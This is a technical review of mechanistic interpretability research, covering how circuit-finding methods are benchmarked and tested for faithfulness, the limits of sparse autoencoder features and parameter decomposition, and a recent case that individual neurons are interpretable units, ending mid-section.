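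The same compensation can also make gradient estimates inaccurate. When later layers undo most of a component's direct effect, its total effect is a small difference between two large numbers, which is the case GradDrop was designed for. For the neuron whose direct effect was 12.2 times its total effect, other paths cancelled about 92% of the direct effect, assuming the direct and total effects had the same sign.

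Even exact measurements depend on the corrupted prompt. Kramár and colleagues score each head's output as well as its query, partly because a query that is the same on the original and corrupted prompts has no measured effect. Estimates also depend on the replacement values. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found a typical error of 4.9% when they replaced activations with values from other prompts, and 13.2% when they used zeros.

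More accurate scores do not always lead to a more faithful circuit. Hanna and colleagues built circuits from both exact and estimated scores, and the exact scores only sometimes gave the most faithful circuit. Zhang and Wang found that their five-step correction gave better circuits than both plain edge attribution patching and EAP-IG in five of six tests. In the sixth, the IOI task on Gemma-2-2B, the corrected circuit matched the full model less closely than the one from plain attribution patching.

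## Tests of whether discovered circuits are faithful, stable and specific

Faithfulness tests on whole circuits show whether the selected components work together. For years, most researchers chose their own prompts, models and metric for these tests, so their results were hard to compare.

### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods under the same conditions. Its four tasks are IOI, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour when the prompt states the colour, and answering school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an Easy and a Challenge part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Results for each model cover only the tasks it can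 do reasonably well. GPT-2 small gets 6% of the colour questions right, for example, so it appears only under IOI. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version, and part of the test data is private so that nobody can tune a method to it.

One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. The other compares ways of locating a single intermediate value, such as the carried 1 in an addition. For a circuit *C*, faithfulness is

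*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference, *M* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model.

Each method must supply circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges, and Mueller and colleagues plot *f* against size. They summarise the curve with two scores. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line *f* = 1, so 0 is best. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.

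CPR can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of the two prompts, reached a CPR of 3.20 for IOI on Gemma-2, which means its circuits had about three times the full model's logit difference on average across circuit sizes. Such circuits are useful for finding the parts that promote a behaviour, but they describe the model poorly. CMD is closer to faithfulness in the usual sense.

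Circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges have little influence on CMD because they make up only a tenth of the size axis. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at 2% of the edges or below and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.03, which is as good as many of the leading results. A low CMD is therefore weak evidence that circuits small enough for a person to study are faithful.

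### Which methods did best

The table gives CMD for some of the methods and tasks.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama-3.1, IOI | Llama-3.1, colour questions | Llama-3.1, ARC Easy | Llama-3.1, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
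| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended prompts is the best method overall on both scores, but plain edge attribution patching did at least as well on Llama's multiple-choice tasks. Task difficulty seems to matter more than model size. The IOI scores are no worse for Llama-3.1 than for GPT-2 small, which is about 70 times smaller, but Llama's scores get much worse on the science questions.

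Attribution patching of whole components had a much worse CMD than edge attribution patching on every task, and on Llama's science questions it barely beat random selection. The benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits built from whole components cannot be very sparse. Results were more mixed on CPR, where a whole-component version with integrated gradients scored higher than any edge method on Llama's colour questions.

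The poor result for exact patching on Qwen is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given the method too few examples because it is so slow. Another possible explanation they give is that edges interact, which measuring each edge's effect separately does not capture. Their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit-finding methods from three teams in a workshop competition that used the same benchmark.

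One team's best entry combined existing methods by averaging the edge scores from three kinds of attribution patching and from an edge pruning run that started from attribution scores. This raised CPR for IOI from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2 small, and from 1.63 to 1.88 on Qwen-2.5. The team submitted results only for these two small models.

Another team noticed that an edge's score can be positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. They resampled the training prompts many times, discarded edges whose sign was inconsistent, and chose the circuit with an optimisation program instead of taking the top-scoring edges. Arad and colleagues single out the method's CMD results as especially strong, although these only matched existing results on several tasks. On Llama's colour questions, the method's CMD was 0.45, far worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

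A third team scored complete paths from input to output. Its method matched the best CMD on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but its CMD was 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the ranking depended on the metric. They did not compare running times, and many combinations of model and task have no entry, so the competition provides little evidence about which methods scale.

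### Learned features compared with neurons

The track for intermediate values tests what the unit of a circuit should be. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, which requires carrying a 1. To test whether certain features hold the carry, a researcher replaces their values with those from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they do hold it, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in the XOR experiments.

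The methods differ in how they divide the hidden vector before choosing what to copy. Some select from the vector's individual entries, which are labeled neurons in the benchmark, although most are in the residual stream rather than an MLP layer. Others select from the features of published sparse autoencoders. Distributed alignment search learns new directions, which are trained to make the interventions succeed. The table shows accuracy on Llama-3.1, averaged over layers. The last row comes from an additional dataset about cities.

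| Value to locate | Directions trained for the purpose | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried 1 in addition | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Right answer letter, colour questions | 94% | 86% | 80% | 77% |
| Continent of a city | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |

Excluding IOI, neurons averaged 1 to 14 points higher than autoencoder features in all 16 comparisons across Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the same training procedure chose which neurons or features to copy. In the best layer, the gap was often small. For the answer letter in Llama, for example, the scores were 100% and 99%.

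The specially trained directions' lead means less because they were optimised for the measure used to score them, and because a researcher can train them only after guessing which value to look for. In the shared task, two versions with added nonlinear functions did even better, raising accuracy for the continent from 75% to about 84%. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including one the model does not use.

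### How the test changes the score

The benchmark fixes one way of ablating the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined what happens when the method varies. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

Miller and colleagues mainly examined the published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which had kept 87% of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues described this circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated edges at specific positions, which most closely matches the original claim. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from another prompt instead of averages,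 and lower still when they ablated at every token position.

The faithfulness percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 500%)/2, or 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures with the second.

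The average also hides large differences between prompts. On some prompts, the IOI circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference, and even the scores for the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore average close to 100% because very high scores on some prompts offset low scores on others.

Other circuits were equally sensitive to the ablation method. A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays, found in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, scored much worse when ablation used activations from another prompt than when it used average activations. This is partly because the other prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the ablated components promote a wrong answer. The researchers who found this circuit were only trying to locate the recall step, so the low score does not refute their finding.

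Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, so a circuit that passes must include the components that determine that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the effect of those components, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next.

ACDC did poorly on compiled transformers when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted inputs, because the list of true edges included one that carried only token positions. A circuit needs that edge under zero ablation, but not when the replacement activations come from corrupted inputs. After Miller and colleagues corrected the list, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

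### What a high score supports

A high faithfulness score supports the fairly narrow claim that the circuit is enough to reproduce the metric on average, on prompts like the ones tested and with the rest of the network held at particular values. A researcher who wants to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" in these sentences can still concentrate on the circuit and treat everything else as fixed.

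A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is faithful on individual prompts unless the researcher also reports the spread, and showing this for every possible input requires a proof. Nor does the score show that the model needs the circuit, since another part of the network might do the same job. A circuit containing most of the network would also score well, as would one made of components that the model uses for every task. Researchers need a separate test for each of these possibilities.

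### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two are from compiled transformers. Two are from small transformers, where one continues repeated sequences ("induction") and the other completes Python documentation. The last two, IOI and Greater-Than, are from GPT-2 small.

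| Test | What a circuit must do to pass | Compiled (both) | Induction | Python documentation | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outperform the model about as often as the model outperforms it | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Leave a remainder whose performance is unrelated to the full model's | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Contain no edge that matters as little as a random extra one | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

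To test minimality, Shi and colleagues estimated how much the output changes when a useless edge is removed. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change, repeating this up to 10,000 times. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it does not cause an unusually large change by comparison. The Greater-Than and IOI circuits failed this test, and could lose about half and a fifth of their edges, respectively, with little effect on faithfulness.

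Failing the equivalence test is less damaging, because the test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that recovered 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would score below the model every time and fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also limited evidence. It means that the data show no clear departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

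The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. Those for IOI and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more harm than removing the same number of random edges from outside it.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage done by removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. When they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, ablating the entire model hurt performance on IOI and Greater-Than less than ablating the circuit alone. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

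### Agreement within a task and between tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposes two further requirements. A circuit should be *consistent*, meaning that mostly the same parts matter on every example of a task, and *specific*, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. None of the tests described above checks for specificity.

They used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. The procedure was as follows:

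1. Score every unit on each of 1,000 examples, using either EAP-IG or relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with other propagation rules.
2. Take the top 10% of units as the circuit for that example.
3. Form the task's circuit from the units that appear in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits.
4. Set the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples, both for this task and for the other five.

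The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed. The test was run once with attention heads and MLP layers as the units and once with single MLP neurons.

| Measure | Heads and layers, EAP-IG | Heads and layers, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
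| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and layers were consistent but hardly specific. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were more specific but less consistent. Only 3.9% of neurons, or roughly 900 to 1,400 in these models, appeared in at least half the examples, and almost none appeared in as many as 85%. The 3.9% is still far more than chance, because neurons picked at random would almost never appear in half the examples.

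Ablating most of the circuits hurt task performance more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and layers. The clearest exception was Boolean logic, where the same components recurred across examples but removing them made little difference. Recurrence alone is therefore not evidence that a component matters. Another exception was the neuron circuit for IOI, whose removal did not change IOI accuracy.

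The circuits lack specificity because they overlap. Li and Subramani measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For circuits of heads and layers found with EAP-IG, the average index between two different tasks was 0.56. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general-purpose role.

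Li and Subramani ablated only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's. This usually reduced accuracy on the other tasks as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, for which the ablation removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The size of the units partly explains the result. Each Gemma model has 26 MLP layers among its 234 components, and its EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers. A circuit with 10% of the components, about 23, therefore includes most of the MLP layers, and a model without them could hardly do any task. Relevance patching selected fewer MLP layers, but ablating its circuits did little more harm than ablating random components, so any gap could only be small.

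Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros did not change the conclusions. But neither method uses activations from a corrupted version of each prompt, which would disturb general processing less. The study supports the claim that disabling these circuits is a poor way to switch off one ability. It is weaker evidence that the same MLP layers do nothing specific to each task, because a layer of polysemantic neurons could perform different computations on different inputs.

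Sparse autoencoder features did not resolve the trade-off. On Gemma 2 2B, circuits of features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani conclude that heads and layers are too coarse to isolate the mechanism for a task, while neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole. They advise against treating intervention on a circuit as a precise way to control a model, and suggest the idea of a "fuzzy" circuit whose membership varies with the input. They also say the overlap may be real, since training could favour parts that many tasks reuse. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters and none of their tasks takes several steps, so larger models may behave differently.

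Switching attribution methods changed the circuits more than switching tasks did. For the same task, the circuits of heads and layers from EAP-IG and relevance patching had a Jaccard index of 0.23, less than half the index between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

### Resampled data and changed settings

A circuit can also change when only the sample of prompts changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a component's importance as an average over all the prompts that could represent a task. A study estimates this average from a limited sample, so it should report a measure of uncertainty with its circuit.

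Researchers tested edge attribution patching and three variants on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To imitate collecting new data, they resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the whole search on each resample. They also generated new prompts, paraphrased existing ones, varied how strongly they corrupted the inputs, and combined scores using either the mean or the median.

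The circuits varied a great deal under nearly all of these changes, and no method was consistently more stable than the others. Some of the instability came from differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge on each prompt for GPT-2 small on IOI, the effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. Gradient estimates added further error.

Selecting a circuit by applying a cut-off to edge scores makes the differences between samples look larger. If many edges have nearly equal average scores around the cut-off, a slightly different sample reorders them, and some enter or leave the circuit even though no score has changed much. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have a Jaccard index of 80/120, or 0.67. Low overlap is therefore compatible with agreement on the most important edges, and redundant edges can replace each other without affecting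 faithfulness. However, low overlap does count against any claim that depends on the exact list of edges. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuit changes, which multiplies the computation a search requires.

### The same algorithm in different models

The evidence is more favourable to circuits when researchers compare the roles of components rather than their identities. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had published 154 snapshots taken over 300 billion tokens of training. The team looked each time for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than, gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement.

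Models of different sizes acquired the same kinds of attention head at similar points in training. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models learned indirect object identification (IOI) or just before. Individual heads later lost their roles and others took them over, but performance did not fall and the overall algorithm for IOI stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models.

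In GPT-2 small, negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, whereas heads of the same type in the Pythia models mostly lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps with the task. Larger models also needed larger circuits, and circuit size could change considerably during training even when the algorithm did not.

These findings are compatible with the instability reported by Li and Subramani and by Méloux and colleagues. Two circuits can share few edges even if each contains a head that finds the repeated name and another that copies the remaining one. Descriptions of components' roles may therefore apply to a larger model even when lists of components do not, so researchers would not have to start each analysis from scratch.

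The test was favourable, though, because Tigges and colleagues chose simple tasks that even small models can learn. They also measured how strongly heads performed roles already known from earlier work, so they could have missed an unfamiliar mechanism in a larger model. They followed the algorithm in detail only for IOI. They measured task performance in the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, but did not analyse their circuits because finding them would have taken too much computation.

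## Inspections of neurons and learned features in trained models

In Li and Subramani's tests, circuits made of heads and layers hardly differed between tasks, while circuits made of neurons had little in common between examples. Researchers may therefore be dividing the network into the wrong units. A good unit would do one job, so that its attribution score measured one thing, and it would be part of the network rather than a product of the method that found it. Researchers have tried using neurons, features that a second network learns from the activations, and pieces of the weight matrices as units.

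### The cat-and-car neuron

Doubts about whether each neuron has a single role began with image models. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. To find out what a neuron responds to, they looked at the photographs that activated it most and generated images that activated it even more. Many neurons had a clear role, such as detecting curves or dog heads. But neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

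The paper also described a car detector that combined signals for windows, wheels and car bodies. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. This was the original example of superposition, the hypothesis later studied in the toy models.

Language models looked worse. In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. For each neuron, the procedure had three steps:

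1. Show GPT-4 some text excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation.
2. Give GPT-4 only the explanation, and have it predict the activations on other excerpts.
3. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Only about 1.7% of the neurons got an explanation that scored above 0.7, the score at which an explanation accounts for about half of the variation in activation. A low score could mean either that the neuron had no simple role or that GPT-4 had missed it. Many researchers took the first view and turned to learned features.

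### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

If a feature is a direction that cuts across many neurons, a second network might be able to find it. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, describe the aim as turning dense activations into sparse features that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector *x*, such as the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream, and computes

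*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>e</sub>), *x̂* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>d</sub>

The list *f* has one entry for each feature, often tens of thousands in all, and column *i* of *W*<sub>d</sub> is the direction of feature *i*. In the basic design, training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>

with the columns of *W*<sub>d</sub> held to length 1. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of the activation, and the second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength. Nobody tells the autoencoder what to look for. Researchers work out what a feature means afterwards, from the texts that activate it and from what happens when they change its strength.

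Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. It found thousands of features, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). A human rater scored neurons and features on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, and the features scored much higher.

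A year later, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that these included features for cities, people, chemical elements and programming syntax, and that amplifying or suppressing a feature changed the model's responses. The researchers had no estimate of how many features the model had in total. They thought finding all of them might take more computing power than was used to train the model.

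### What the features leave out

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, partly because of its sparsity penalty. Suppose an activation contains a single feature at strength 1. If *f* is the reconstructed strength and *λ* is the weight of the penalty, training minimises (1 − *f*)² + *λf*, which gives *f* = 1 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.2, the feature is reconstructed at 0.9. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and dropping the penalty, but they still fail to reconstruct part of the activation.

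Autoencoders do not fully reconstruct a model's activations, and the part they miss affects the model's predictions. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. Wes Gurnee found in the same year that autoencoder errors in GPT-2 small changed the model's predictions about two to four times as much as random errors of the same size. A circuit of features therefore needs an extra component in each layer for what the autoencoder missed, because without it researchers are studying a somewhat different network.

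Dictionary size also changes the features, a problem known as *feature splitting*. In Anthropic's one-layer model, a small dictionary had one base64 feature, while a larger one had three, covering letters, digits and encoded text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature became two in a dictionary four times as large and eleven in the largest. The number of components in a feature circuit therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and nothing in the model determines which size is right.

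*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate a word's first letter. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" would activate on most such words but not on a few, such as "short", because a more specific feature for "short" indicated the first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1, two separate features incur a penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature along the diagonal between them copies the activation equally well at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. The word "short" always starts with S, so the combined feature never causes an error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models. A researcher who ablated the "starts with S" feature would find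 that it mattered for "snake" but not for "short", and might wrongly conclude that the model spells the two words by different mechanisms.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would find the right units. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction of the activations improved. Some features improved it, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others only repeated, in a different form, information that the smaller dictionary already represented. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it split many of them into parts. An "Einstein" feature, for example, split into directions related to science, Germany and fame. A larger dictionary therefore captures features that a smaller one misses,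 but it also contains features that are not basic units.

Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,072 features on the same Llama 3 8B activations from different random starts, only about 30% of the features matched. Summary scores for interpretability do not show which dictionary is better, because autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can get scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on trained transformers.

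Many of the features are still easy to recognise and change the model's behaviour in the expected way. But the defects weaken any claim that depends on the exact list of features in a circuit, and a circuit search returns such a list. In the benchmark tests on intermediate values, copying autoencoder features also worked less well than copying entries of the activation vector directly.

### Dividing up the weights

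Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights, not the activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = Σ<sub>c</sub> *u*<sub>c</sub>*v*<sub>c</sub>ᵀ

Piece *c* detects one direction in its input, *v*<sub>c</sub>, and writes to one direction in its output, *u*<sub>c</sub>. There are infinitely many ways to divide a matrix into such pieces, and the method searches for one in which each input needs only a few of them.

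To do so, it trains a small network that predicts the importance *g*<sub>c</sub> of every piece on the current input, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between *g*<sub>c</sub> and 1 and runs the model. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, and one with importance 0 can end up anywhere from zero to full strength. Training requires the weakened model to give the same output as the original, and a penalty keeps the importances low.

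Because the program weakens many pieces at once, it can detect some of the redundancy that single ablations miss. If it gave both components in the max(*a*, *b*) network an importance of 0, most random draws would weaken both, and the output would fall below 1. Training therefore has to mark at least one of them as important. The pieces also add up to the original weights, so they leave no remainder in each layer, unlike an autoencoder.

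Most tests of the method have used toy models, and its results on language models are modest. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences. In GPT-2 small, it found parts of the model that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball, but this is far short of a verified decomposition of the whole model.

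Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, expects researchers to use different units of analysis for different parts of a model. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicted that they would use parameter decomposition for attention and a relative of the sparse autoencoder for the residual stream. He considered MLP layers already fairly sparse and tractable.

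### Smaller units and larger searches

Every step towards finer units enlarges the search. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so there are 66 ways to pair an earlier layer with a later one. With 25,000 features in each layer, roughly the size of a widely used public set of autoencoders for this model, the number of possible edges between layers is

66 × 25,000² ≈ 4.1 × 10<sup>10</sup>

| Unit in GPT-2 small | Number of units | Possible edges |
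|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 156 | About 32,900 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 6.2 × 10<sup>8</sup>, between layers |
| Autoencoder features, 25,000 per layer | 300,000 | 4.1 × 10<sup>10</sup>, between layers |

ACDC needed 0.57 seconds per edge on 200 sentences. At that rate, testing all the feature edges would take about 740 years. Even edge attribution patching would need about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> multiplications per token to score them, about 250,000 times as many as a forward pass. Storing a four-byte score for each edge would take 165 gigabytes.

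A search on one prompt is much easier because most features are inactive. If 50 features per layer are active on a token, there are 66 × 50² = 165,000 possible edges at that position. Attention can also carry information to later positions, which raises the total to about 17 million for a 14-token sentence. Many of these edges will have effects near zero. Researchers use this sparsity when they build attribution graphs from transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers.

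Different prompts activate different features. An explanation of one prompt can ignore the features that are inactive on it, but an explanation of a behaviour has to cover every feature that becomes active on any relevant input. Moving from components to features therefore makes each unit easier to interpret, but makes explanations of single prompts harder to extend to a general account.

Finer units can still give small circuits. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), about 100 autoencoder features explained most of a small Pythia model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of that performance took about 1,500 neurons. This was a strong argument for learned features, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, weakened it. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons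 were enough on the same kind of agreement task. Part of the earlier gap arose because *Sparse Feature Circuits* treated the entries of an MLP layer's output as neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer, just after the nonlinearity.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He claims that researchers misread the early examples of polysemantic neurons, including the ones he had helped to publish.

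He now describes neuron 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle has a similar outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. The Hindustan Times reports that it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Almost any two things have something in common, so a shape shared by cats and cars would be weak evidence for the new description. The further cases are stronger evidence because the description separates pointed cat faces from blunt dog faces, which "cats and cars" would not predict.

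Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that, despite the reinterpretation, the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. A researcher who sees this neuron in a circuit still has to find out which kind of object activated it.

Cammarata also disputes that the car feature was spread over dog neurons, as it appeared to be. He writes that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons to recover the car, and that the network was therefore not storing a car there. He knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

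He blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture. When he retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons that combined unrelated concepts. The main toy models could not have shown this because their features were independent, so the networks had no related features to merge. The result may not carry over to everything a language model represents, because image classifiers sort pictures into categories that fall naturally into groups.

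For the mixed responses that remain, he proposes *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then, during training, learns to detect others related to it. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last look unrelated to anyone who sees only the finished neuron.

### Neuron poles and the two audits

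Cammarata's figures for language models count *neuron poles*. In many recent models, an MLP neuron multiplies two numbers:

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

Here *g* and *u* are fixed vectors, and SiLU passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation *a* takes the sign of the second factor. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream, so a positive activation pushes the stream towards *w* and a negative one pushes it away. A pole is one of these two signs.

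In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate poles. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore has two poles with one job each. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. If 90% of poles had a single job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have a single job at both poles.

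He also went back to GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds just one main meaning for about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500. A sample of that size has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way.

The 70% figure and the 1.7% figure from 2023 measure different things. The older one required an automatic explanation to predict a neuron's activations fairly closely. The newer one requires the neuron to have one main meaning, and a neuron could easily meet the newer standard and fail the older one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, likewise warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The two figures in that comparison also come from different models, and the later one is for poles rather than neurons.

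### Testing the descriptions

In November 2026, Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each MLP layer in such a model is divided into many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

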